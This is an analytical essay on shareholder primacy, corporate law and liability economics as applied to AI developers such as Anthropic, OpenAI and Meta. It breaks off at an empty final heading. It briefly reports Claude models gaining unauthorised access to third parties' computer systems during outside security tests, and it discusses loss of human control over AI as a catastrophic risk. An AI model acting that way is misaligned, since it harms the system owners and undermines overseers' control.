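# Shareholder value and the public in the governance of AI companies

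## What shareholder value means, and who cannot bargain with an AI company

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence are mostly business corporations. Investors supply the money, a board of directors controls it, and managers run the company under the board. In the United States, those managers work under the *shareholder value norm*, the legal and cultural expectation that they raise the financial value of the shareholders' stake. *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy* (Lipton, 2025) sets out one defense of the norm, that contracts, markets and regulation protect employees, customers and communities better than a duty inside the company would. On this view, a firm that pollutes or sells unsafe products faces penalties and loses customers and staff. But an AI developer can also harm people who have never dealt with it, and some of them cannot avoid the harm.

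### Some terms

Shareholders are a company's *residual claimants*, meaning they get what is left after it has met its contractual and legal obligations. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a ruling of Delaware's business court, Laster (2024) gives the example of a company worth $100 that owes its creditors $70, which leaves $30 for the shareholders. If the company's value falls to $60, the creditors take everything and the shareholders get nothing. If its value rises, the shareholders get every dollar above $70. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Its shareholders have a claim only to what is left after it has met that obligation and all its others.

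An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who took no part in it, rather than on the decision-maker. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients bear a cost that does not appear in the developer's accounts. They are *third parties*, people affected by a firm who have no contract with it. Externalities can also be good, as when a laboratory publishes research that its rivals use for free.

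A change is *efficient*, in the sense economists use here, when the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Suppose a translation model saves publishers $10 million a year and costs translators $4 million. Adopting it is efficient even if the translators receive no compensation.

*Transaction costs* are the costs of finding the other parties, agreeing terms with them and enforcing the deal. A developer that wanted the consent of everyone its next model might endanger would have to negotiate with several billion people. *Exit* means escaping a firm's effects by selling, quitting, switching supplier or moving away. A software company can switch to another developer's model, but switching would not protect anyone from a pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help.

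### What the law requires

In the United States, a company is governed by the corporate law of the state where it chooses to incorporate, and most large companies have chosen Delaware. Delaware's statute lets a corporation pursue any lawful business, and Lund and Pollman (2023) point out in *Corporate Purpose* that this wording does not require directors to maximise shareholder value. Judges derived that expectation from directors' *fiduciary duty*, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders.

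The most famous statement of the idea of shareholder value comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's 1919 decision in *Dodge v. Ford*. John and Horace Dodge owned a stake in the Ford Motor Company and had grown used to large special dividends. In 1916, Henry Ford stopped these dividends and announced that the profits would go into hiring more workers and cutting the price of cars (Financial History, 2022). The brothers sued. The court left Ford's plans for expansion alone but sided with the brothers on the dividend, writing that "[a] business corporation is organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the ..."

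Scholars disagree about how much weight to give that sentence. Rhee (2023) calls it a gratuitous remark. Mark Roe's study of the background, *Dodge v. Ford* (2021), also casts doubt on Henry Ford's altruism. Ford had a very profitable monopoly, needed cash for an enormous new factory, and had raised wages partly to keep unions out. Telling the court that he was pursuing monopoly profit would have hurt the brand. The case may therefore show more about what happens when a company's owner will not admit to a commercial motive than about what happens to a generous company.

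The Delaware courts had a better test in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Two men controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, and eBay held a minority stake. The two adopted a "poison pill", a device that penalises anyone who acquires too many shares, and defended it as a way to preserve the site's public-service culture after their deaths. The judge admired the aim but struck down the pill. He held that because the directors had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, they had to promote the corporation's value for its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He added that nobody could have objected if the two men had been the only stockholders.

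The craigslist directors lost partly because courts scrutinize poison pills closely. Ordinary decisions fall under the *business judgment rule*, which means that courts do not second-guess informed, disinterested decisions that directors make in good faith. The same opinion lists charitable gifts, higher wages and the promotion of a corporate culture as choices a court will leave alone, so long as someone could rationally think that they eventually help stockholders. An AI developer that held back a model for three months of safety testing could argue that an accident would lose it customers, and a judge would almost certainly accept that reason. A board would be at legal risk if it openly said that it did not care that the delay would never benefit stockholders.

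The duty narrows when a company is up for sale. In *Revlon* (1986) the directors of the cosmetics firm accepted one bidder's offer of $57.25 a share although a rival had promised to top it, in part because the favoured bidder would support the price of notes Revlon had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once directors decide to sell, they must get the best price for the stockholders. The noteholders had their contract and could claim nothing more. By the same logic, the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation selling its AI business for cash could not take a lower bid because the bidder had a better safety record. There are two ways round this limit. Some states have passed "constituency statutes", which let directors weigh other groups' interests even in a sale, and in Delaware since 2015 the approval of fully informed shareholders has generally ended a court's inquiry into the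 price, as Lipton (2019) explains in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Shareholder Primacy*.

Scholars disagree about whether these cases establish a general rule of shareholder value. Among those whom Lund and Pollman cite, Stephen Bainbridge thinks they do, while Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon think that this reading goes too far. Neither reading gives outsiders a claim. In the 2024 case, a Meta shareholder had asked the court to make the company's directors answer for harm to the wider economy. Laster wrote in his ruling that directors owe their duties to the stockholders of the company they serve. They may consider effects on employees or society as a means to lasting value, and they may not break the law for profit, even where the fine would be smaller than the gain. Beyond that, he wrote, state corporate law is the wrong tool for externalities, because Delaware is a small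 state and companies that disliked its social policy could incorporate elsewhere. As the title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) indicates, boards may try to reduce the harm they do to others but have no obligation to do so.

### Why the norm binds anyway

If courts defer so readily, the pressure on managers must come mostly from shareholders. Only shareholders elect directors, and, as Lipton notes, courts enforce directors' duties only when shareholders disagree among themselves. Institutions such as mutual funds hold 70 to 80 percent of the equity in the thousand largest American companies, so a few dozen phone calls can reach the holders of most of the votes. Lipton gives the example of PLX Technology, where the investment firm Potomac took a stake in 2013 and urged the company to find a buyer. The board preferred its long-term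 plan, so Potomac nominated three candidates of its own, won the support of holders of 70 percent of the stock, and soon secured a sale at $6.50 a share. In 2018, years after the sale, a judge found that Potomac's representative on the board had breached his duties by pursuing a quick profit.

Companies also pay executives partly in shares, so managers who sacrifice the share price lose some of their own wealth. Since the financial crisis, federal law has called for companies to disclose how top executives' pay compares with shareholders' returns, and has given shareholders an advisory vote on that pay. The threat of a takeover adds to the pressure on managers. Lund and Pollman describe how the hostile bids of the 1980s turned boards' attention to the share price, since a low price invited a buyer who would replace the management.

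These pressures affect some AI developers more than others. At the time of Laster's ruling, Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held 13.6 percent of the equity but a majority of the votes, because his shares carried ten votes each. No raider can buy Meta against his will, and no fund can vote him out. The remaining pressure comes from his stake, then worth about $67.6 billion, and from a rule that even outside directors must own at least $750,000 of Meta stock. A controlling founder is free to spend the company's money on safety, but most of the founder's own wealth depends on the decision.

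### Who can bargain, and who can leave

The defence of the shareholder value norm depends on how well people outside the boardroom can protect their own interests. Among people affected by an AI developer, some groups can do this far better than others.

| Group | Can they bargain with the developer? | Can they exit? | What else protects them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Yes, over price and terms before they invest | Yes, by selling, once the shares trade | Directors' duties, securities law, votes where their shares carry them |
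| Employees | Yes, and scarce researchers have most leverage | Yes, by quitting, sometimes at the cost of unvested shares | Employment and whistleblower law |
| Business customers | Large ones can; small ones accept standard terms | Yes, at the cost of switching | Contract law, competing suppliers |
| Consumers | No, beyond taking or leaving the terms | Usually; less easily for children or dependent users | Consumer protection, product liability |
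| Displaced workers | No; some can bargain with their own employer through a union | Only by changing occupation | Unemployment insurance, retraining, public spending |
| Neighbours of data centres | Sometimes, through local planning decisions | Only by moving house | Zoning, environmental and utility regulation |
| The public exposed to a catastrophe | No | No | Safety regulation, criminal law, liability up to what the company can pay |
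| People abroad | No, unless they are customers | Seldom | Their own governments' laws, where those reach the developer; treaties |
| Future people | No | No | Whatever present governments and companies choose to do for them |

The standard defence fits business customers best. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two of them, which observers take to be SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Clients of that size can expect the company to listen to them. Individual users have less bargaining power, and they cannot negotiate over risks that neither they nor Anthropic fully understands. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic describes these users as a route to selling to their employers, and concedes that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood".

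Investors lack some of the protections in the table at some companies. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that people who buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market will have no voice in running it. They can still refuse to buy at the offered price, or sell their shares. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have nothing comparable to withhold. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has promised $200 million towards work with governments on economic disruption, but this is a gift, and the company decides its size.

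A case from Canada shows how little outsiders may know about an AI company's decisions that affect them. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account whose owner seemed to be planning gun violence. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation on AI and company law, a safety team urged telling the authorities, but the leadership only closed the account because the threat did not meet the company's internal threshold. In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and seven lawsuits followed. The town's residents had no reason to know that the threshold existed and no contract through which to ask for a lower one.

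### Catastrophic and diffuse harm

The harms to people without a contract come in two kinds, and protections that work for one may fail for the other. *Diffuse harm* affects many people slightly, through worse public debate, lower wages or a higher electricity bill. The complaint against Meta gives many examples. It alleged that the company changed Facebook's algorithm to favour reshared posts because this kept people on the site, although employees wrote in internal memos that it was making Facebook "an angrier place". Each user loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and the transaction costs of acting together are high. But the damage builds up visibly, so a regulator can measure it and act to correct it.

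*Catastrophic harm* is rare, sudden and very large, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus or the loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. After such harm, there may be no chance to correct the mistake, and the company cannot pay for the damage. In an invented example, a developer worth $2 trillion considers a release with a one in a thousand chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is $2 billion, and a release that earns them $10 billion looks worthwhile to them.

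### The legal forms of the leading developers

Several developers have adopted a legal form other than the ordinary corporation, usually the *public benefit corporation* (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. The main American developers had the following structures in late 2026.

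- **Anthropic:** a Delaware PBC, with a trust of financially disinterested trustees that elects directors. It filed in October 2026 to list its shares. Its founders will largely run it through a special class of share, by the reading of thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.
- **OpenAI:** a Delaware PBC since October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit foundation that holds about 26 percent of it. Microsoft holds about 27 percent.
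- **Alphabet** (the parent of Google): an ordinary corporation with publicly traded shares.
- **Microsoft:** also an ordinary corporation with publicly traded shares.
- **Meta:** an ordinary publicly traded corporation, organised in Delaware at the time of the 2024 ruling, with two classes of stock that gave Zuckerberg control.
- **SpaceX, with xAI:** Elon Musk's xAI spent about a year, from 2023 to 2024, as a Nevada PBC and then became a standard corporation, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*. It is now part of SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026 at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion.

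## The case for shareholder value, with everyone else protected by contract and law

The most famous defence of shareholder value, the economist Milton Friedman's newspaper essay *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), is mostly about who has the right to spend a company's money. Friedman described a corporate executive as an employee of the shareholders who must run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". He argued that an executive who cuts pollution more than the law or the company's own interest requires is spending other people's money. Shareholders may pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or employees through lower wages. Friedman called this a tax, with the executive deciding who pays, how much they pay and what the money buys, although no voter elected him.

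Friedman also doubted that executives would spend the money well. Someone who is good at making and selling a product has no special knowledge of inflation, and an executive who holds down a price to fight it may only cause a shortage. He replied that people who thought some problems too urgent to leave to politics had failed to persuade their fellow citizens and wanted to get their way undemocratically. Spamann and Fisher (2022), in *Corporate Purpose: Theoretical and Empirical Foundations/Confusions*, apply this argument to climate change. A higher fuel tax set off France's "yellow vest" protests in 2018, and Spamann and Fisher ask why wealthy executives and shareholders should be free to raise fuel prices by restricting supply.

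AI developers make choices of this kind. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists very aggressive biology filters among the costly steps the company has taken for safety. Such filters hinder would-be bioterrorists but can also hinder medical researchers, and no legislature decided how strict they should be.

But Friedman's objection depends on what the owners want. He accepted that people might set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and that the sole owner of a business may give up as much profit as he likes. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anyone who buys the shares after that warning can hardly complain that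 the lost profit is an unauthorised tax. Meta is a harder case, because if Mark Zuckerberg gave up profit for safety, most of it would belong to other shareholders.

### From the shareholders' remainder to everyone's gain

Friedman says little in his essay about why a company's profit should be a good measure of its value to everyone else. The standard economic answer comes from the law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). They argue that everyone who deals with the company except the shareholders has agreed terms in advance, so the shareholders, as residual claimants, gain or lose by whatever the managers do next.

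Suppose a developer takes in $10 billion a year from customers. It owes $3 billion to its staff, $5 billion to the cloud company that supplies its computing power and $1 billion to its lenders, which leaves $1 billion for the shareholders. An engineer finds a way to serve more customers with the same chips, which brings in another $400 million. The new customers would not pay unless the service was worth at least that much to them, and the staff, the cloud company and the lenders still receive what they are owed. The whole $400 million goes to the shareholders, so they have the strongest reason to press for such improvements. They also bear the first losses, so they have a reason to stop a project that costs more than it brings in.

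The law is supposed to deal with whatever the contracts leave out. If serving the extra customers did $100 million of damage to people who live near the data centre, $400 million would overstate the gain. A tax or a damages award of $100 million would correct this. The shareholders would keep $300 million, which is also the net gain to everyone taken together. Without the tax, they would gain $400 million even if the damage came to $600 million. The general relation is simple:

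change in total value = change in profit + change in everyone else's position

If contracts and law hold the last term at zero, the decision that maximises profit also maximises the total. If they only keep it from falling below zero, the total still rises whenever profit does, but a company may pass up changes that would help its customers more than itself.

In *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that this view had prevailed over its rivals. They thought contracts and regulation would protect employees and the public better than a share in control would, not that these groups mattered less than shareholders. According to Bebchuk and Tallarita's *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), even the view's opponents agreed around 2001 that most scholars leaned towards it.

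Spamann and Fisher add a reason that does not depend on profit being a good measure of the total. A share carries no legal right to payment, so shareholders need a commitment from the company more than anyone else does, and they get it mainly by electing the board. This matters for AI developers, which need enormous sums from investors. But investors seem willing to accept a weaker commitment when the prospects are good enough. Anthropic's prospectus kept most control from ordinary shareholders, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion.

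The step from profit to the total needs at least five premises, and each has its critics.

- Contracts protect the people who deal with the company, even from decisions that managers take after signing. Supporters of votes or board seats for employees and users deny this. *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?* notes that modern scholars typically reject the idea that shareholders are the only residual claimants. Where other people's contracts have gaps, a rise in profit may simply be money taken from them.
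- Anyone else who could lose can bargain with the company or get out of the way. Theorists of bargaining failure deny this for the public exposed to a catastrophe.
- The law makes the company pay for all the harm it does to outsiders, and the company has enough money to pay. People who doubt that liability and regulation can control AI developers deny one or both halves of this.
- The company does not shape the law that is supposed to restrain it. Critics of corporate lobbying deny this.
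- Shareholders want money and nothing else from their shares. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales deny this. They think that many shareholders would give up some profit to avoid harm, and that companies should let them vote on it.

The premise about lobbying is especially doubtful for AI. Leo Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, considers outside regulation of AI essential and warns that corporations may undermine it. In 2026 Anthropic shared a draft AI bill with Congress. Nathan Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. In reply, Amodei pointed to Anthropic's support for export controls and for SB 53, a California AI safety law. So Anthropic has supported some restraints and tried to soften others. Spamann and Fisher accept that lobbying may defeat regulation,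 but they think this is a poor reason to hand social decisions to the executives who do the lobbying. That is a fair reply to anyone who would rely on executives' consciences, but the efficiency argument still depends on the law making companies pay for the harm they cause.

### Where contracts do the work

The premises hold quite well for some of the people who deal with AI companies. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft prepared to hire him and key members of his team, and OpenAI reinstated him within days. OpenAI's employees, who held valuable equity, had joined the campaign for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Employees whose departure can threaten a company worth more than $80 billion do not need directors to owe them a special duty in order to get good pay and conditions.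 But they used their bargaining power against a board that answered to a nonprofit mission, so employees' ability to protect themselves may do little for anyone else.

Suppliers of computing power also bargain as equals. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Anthropic's share structure gives its strategic partners only minimal votes. Microsoft and Nvidia are large enough that they could have held out for control, but they seem to have thought that price and contract terms would protect them well enough.

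Large customers can press for safety directly. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). A bank that worries about its clients' data can demand security audits, compensation for a breach and limits on how a developer stores the data, and it can buy from a rival if the developer refuses. To the extent that features that protect the bank also protect people who aren't customers, the developer profits by protecting them too.

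Contracts can leave some people unprotected, though. In four incidents during outside cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' computer systems, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). A customer's contract may require the developer to keep that customer's systems safe, but it doesn't protect the owners of other systems. The article suggests using investors' self-interest to provide some of the missing protection. Securities rules could require independent audits of a developer's most important safety controls, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does for many companies' controls over financial reporting. Shareholders would then learn sooner about failures that might cost them money, but they would have no such reason to care about harm that the company never has to pay for.

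### One goal or several

The second main argument for shareholder value is that it makes managers easier to hold accountable. This argument could succeed even if profit were an imperfect measure of the good a company does. Easterbrook and Fischel argued that a manager who must serve both shareholders and the community is answerable to neither. An AI developer's managers can justify releasing a model early by pointing to the patients it will help, or delaying it by pointing to public safety. They can defend high salaries as fair to staff and low ones as prudent with investors' money. A manager with a single financial goal has fewer excuses when the results are bad.

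*Should Corporations Have a Purpose?* gives three reasons why shareholder value suits this role. First, share prices provide a noisy measure of it every day. Second, shareholders' interests are similar enough that raising the value of the shares generally helps them all in proportion to their holdings. Third, shareholders can vote directors out. Critics reply that shareholders differ in how long they plan to hold their shares and in what else they care about.

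Profit is easier to measure than the benefit of humanity, which is Anthropic's stated aim. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. But directors bound to a single goal may have to set aside the public interest. In the same article, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate.

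The economist Michael Jensen took the argument furthest, holding in 2001 that a company must have one objective because nobody can maximise in more than one dimension at once. As Spamann and Fisher point out, this does not show that the objective has to be profit. Managers can maximise profit subject to a limit on something else, or combine several goals into one by weighting each.

Managers can adjust the weights in a weighted sum until it favours the decision they prefer. A limit is harder to manipulate if someone outside management sets it and can check it. A rule such as "do not release a model that fails this test" may also be clearer than an instruction to maximise long-term share value, which requires a forecast of the distant future. So the accountability argument, though strong against a vague duty to balance everyone's interests, is much weaker against a specific safety rule. Anthropic's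 Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, shows why it matters who controls the rule. According to Calvin's list of complaints, the third version dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk.

Defenders of public benefit corporations argue that directors can stay accountable without a single financial goal. Supporters of Anthropic's trust and of nonprofit control at OpenAI add that people other than shareholders can hold directors to account.

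### Promises that take the place of regulation

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita have a different reason for opposing *stakeholder governance*, which means running a company with duties or accountability to others whom it affects. They think that companies do serious harm to employees, communities and the environment, but that directors will not prevent it and governments should, through regulation and taxes. They do not share the view, which they attribute to Easterbrook and Fischel, that markets and private contracts can take care of everyone other than shareholders.

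Part of the reason is that only shareholders vote for directors. Bebchuk and Tallarita cite research by Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, who found that directors who carried out proposals that most shareholders supported were a fifth less likely to lose their seats. Directors get no similar reward for helping a town or a group of workers. Executive pay also favors shareholders. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, promised that its members would lead their companies for the benefit of all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita looked at 20 companies whose chief executives sat on the association's board and found that, on average, 91 percent of these executives' pay depended on performance, mostly financial. Only three of the companies tied the bonus to a measured result for employees, customers or the environment. At Marriott, one of the three, employee satisfaction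 determined 1 percent of the chief executive's pay and guest satisfaction 2 percent.

Supporters of stakeholder governance deny that votes and pay determine so much of what directors do, a claim that can be tested against evidence of directors' conduct. *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), a memo from the prominent corporate law firm Wachtell Lipton, restated the firm's view that companies urgently need to abandon shareholder primacy.

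The incentive argument also applies to an ordinary public benefit corporation, since shareholders still elect its board. It is weaker at Anthropic, where the trust chooses most of the directors and the founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Even there, executives depend on investors for money and on employees who own shares.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also argue that promises to stakeholders do harm. If directors can justify any decision by pointing to some group that it helps, shareholders will find it harder to remove bad managers. This worry has some basis in history, since most American states passed constituency statutes in the 1980s and 1990s partly because managers who feared takeovers had lobbied for them. The promises may also persuade voters and legislators that companies will look after the public without regulation, and so delay laws that would protect people.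 Friedman feared the opposite, that executives who talked about social responsibility would strengthen the belief that profit is wicked and bring on "the iron fist of Government bureaucrats".

The AI industry provides some evidence for both predictions. Anthropic's warnings about AI give legislators a reason to regulate, and the company has backed some regulation. But its reputation for caution may make its own draft of the rules more persuasive, and thezvi doubted that this draft was clearly better than no law. Nobody can observe how much AI regulation there would have been without the developers' promises, so the claim that promises displace regulation is plausible but unproven.

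### Catastrophic risk as the government's job

Tallarita applied this reasoning to AI in *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. According to Matteo Gatti's review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Tallarita saw Microsoft's offer to hire Altman as a way to buy OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A company can write strict limits on profit-seeking into its charter, but its researchers can take their knowledge to a company without such limits. Investors will also prefer companies with vague limits, so a developer with strict ones will struggle to raise money.

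Tallarita's other objection would hold even if a company's limits worked perfectly. No contract can cover every future event, so a company's design determines who decides when something unexpected happens. That person must also be able to carry out the decision. If an AI system has become uncontrollable, directors may be unable to have it shut down, regardless of who appointed them. Tallarita therefore called for legal controls like those governments use against nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. Board Agenda reported at the time that, until such controls exist, he thought boards could help and private governance had its best chance if developers could make safety profitable.

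Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, interviewed Tallarita on November 10, 2026, about what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Anthropic went public nine days later. Its founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. These votes and the trust make it very hard for outside shareholders to take over the board. But they do not relieve the pressures Tallarita emphasised in 2023, because researchers can still leave for a rival and the next round of investors will be no more patient.

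Friedman and Tallarita both leave public harms to the government, but they interpret a missing law differently. Friedman thinks it shows that its supporters had not persuaded a majority, and that executives should respect that. Tallarita regards the lack of controls on catastrophic AI risk as a gap that governments should fill quickly. Anthropic and others who build safeguards into a company's structure hold that a developer can do something useful in the meantime. Whether they are right depends partly on whether one company's restraint reduces the danger or only lets a less careful rival do the work instead.

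## Why the argument fails when the people harmed cannot bargain

The efficiency argument for shareholder value assumes that anyone who could lose from a company's decision can bargain with it, avoid the harm or recover damages in court. In the classic analysis of such bargaining, *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm, where a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. If he owes nothing, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without it, so keeping the steer still costs him $3. The herd ends up the same size under both rules, which affect only who pays whom.

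Coase also objected to treating the rancher simply as a wrongdoer. Protecting the crops means producing less meat, and he thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious of the two harms. The same reasoning applies to an AI release. A delay that protects the public costs the developer money and may also harm patients or businesses that would have used the model.

The result holds only if bargaining costs nothing. According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), Coase never meant to offer a theorem. He used negotiated solutions as little more than a "convenient fiction" to show what was wrong with the usual theory of externalities. He thought that transaction costs were often high enough to prevent a deal.

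### A release that endangers eight billion people

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a new model and can release it now or spend six months on further safety work. The delay would cost the developer $10bn. An immediate release carries a 2% chance of an accident that does $1,000bn of harm to outsiders, and the extra work would cut that chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would therefore fall by $15bn, from $20bn to $5bn. If nobody else loses from the wait, the delay is efficient, with a net gain of $5bn. If the model's future users would lose more than $5bn by waiting, an immediate release would be better.

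Suppose bargaining costs nothing and the public has the right to block the release. The developer would have to offer the public at least $15bn for its consent, but an early release is worth only $10bn to the developer, so it waits. Now suppose the developer has the right to release whenever it likes. The public could offer it $12bn to wait, and it would accept. The developer delays in both cases, but in the second the public pays for the delay.

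Neither bargain would happen if it had to include eight billion people. Each person's share of the avoided harm is about $1.87. Covering the developer's costs takes $1.25 of that, which leaves a surplus of about 62 cents. Reaching one person, explaining the risk and collecting the money would almost certainly cost more than 62 cents. People would also have a reason to free ride, because the delay would protect them whether or not they paid. If more than a third of the world's population declined to contribute, the rest could not raise $10bn even if they paid everything the delay was worth to them.

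Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If the delay cost $30bn instead of $10bn, an immediate release would be efficient, and the developer could compensate everyone for the extra $15bn of expected harm and still be better off. But eight billion people would have to agree, and any one of them could hold out for a larger payment. When bargaining is this difficult, the legal assignment of the right determines when the release happens as well as who pays.

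Coase considered two alternatives to bargaining. One is to bring all the affected activities under a single owner, as when the owner of a large estate decides how to use each field in light of its effects on the others. He thought this would often be impossible for factory smoke, which may affect "a vast number of people" in many lines of work. The other is government regulation, which he thought particularly likely to help when so many people are involved. He also warned that regulators make mistakes and face political pressure, and that doing nothing may sometimes be cheapest. His argument is therefore a reason to compare imperfect arrangements, including regulation and changes to the company itself, and not a general reason to leave AI developers alone.

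### When the harm exceeds the company's wealth

Liability can achieve some of what bargaining cannot, because victims sue after an accident and nobody has to sign up eight billion people in advance. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would wait, because the delay would save it $15bn in expected damages.

But suppose the developer is worth $100bn. It cannot lose more than that, however large the award against it. The delay lowers the chance of losing $100bn by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth $1.5bn to the shareholders. The delay would cost them $10bn, so the developer releases the model.

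This is the *judgment-proof* problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses it for any party whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. Its example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may also spend too little on safety once the plant is built.

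In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, *L* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)L

Under *strict liability*, a company must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careful. If its assets are smaller than the harm and it cares only about the average financial result, it will minimise

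x + p(x)y

At the best level of care, the last dollar spent reduces expected harm by one dollar. A company whose assets are a tenth of the harm stops spending much earlier, when another dollar would still reduce expected harm by ten dollars. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care at all.

In the release example, liability would be enough on its own for a developer worth more than about $667bn, because 1.5% of that is $10bn. Some developers, including Anthropic, are already worth more than this. But a company of that size may also cause greater harm and may have more to lose by waiting. The table adds a case with the same chances of an accident, in which the possible harm is $10,000bn, the company is worth $1,500bn and the delay costs it $50bn.

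| | Harm of $1,000bn, company worth $100bn | Harm of $10,000bn, company worth $1,500bn |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay to the company | $10bn | $50bn |
| Expected harm that the delay avoids | $15bn | $150bn |
| Most that the delay saves shareholders in liability | $1.5bn | $22.5bn |
| Company value above which liability would be enough | About $667bn | About $3,333bn |

The larger company also releases its model, although a delay would have prevented three times as much harm as it would have cost. Even $22.5bn is an upper limit, because some victims will fail to prove that the model caused their losses.

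Shavell found that the problem is milder under a *negligence* rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would treat the six months of safety work as reasonable care, a developer that did the work would owe nothing even if an accident followed. The delay would then remove its whole 2% risk of ruin instead of just 1.5 points of it. That lowers the value at which liability is enough from $667bn to $500bn. In the $10,000bn case, the value falls to $2,500bn, which is still far above what the company is worth. The rule also requires courts to know what reasonable care is for a kind of system nobody has built before.

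Compulsory insurance is a possible remedy, because companies with few assets have little reason to buy cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to bear. If the law required the developer to insure fully, a fair premium would be $20bn for an immediate release and $5bn after the safety work, so the developer would wait. This only works if the insurer can check that the developer did the work. If it can't, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, as Shavell points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). The insurer would also need $1,000bn to pay the claim, or it would be judgment-proof itself.

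The law could instead bar companies with too few assets from the activity. Shavell objects that this would also exclude some companies that should go ahead. A chemical plant might have a small chance of causing several million dollars of damage, with an expected cost of only $100,000. An owner willing to pay $100,000 for the right to operate might not have several million. For advanced AI, a minimum of $1,000bn in assets would limit the field to a few very large companies.

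No asset requirement helps with extinction, because there would be no victims left to sue, no court to hear the case and no company to pay. Shareholders would die too, so each has a personal reason to avoid it, but nothing makes them pay for other people's deaths or the loss of future generations. Because a much smaller disaster would already make their shares worthless, they would gain nothing financially from a safeguard that turned extinction into a catastrophe that half of humanity survived.

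### Too little safety for customers and workers

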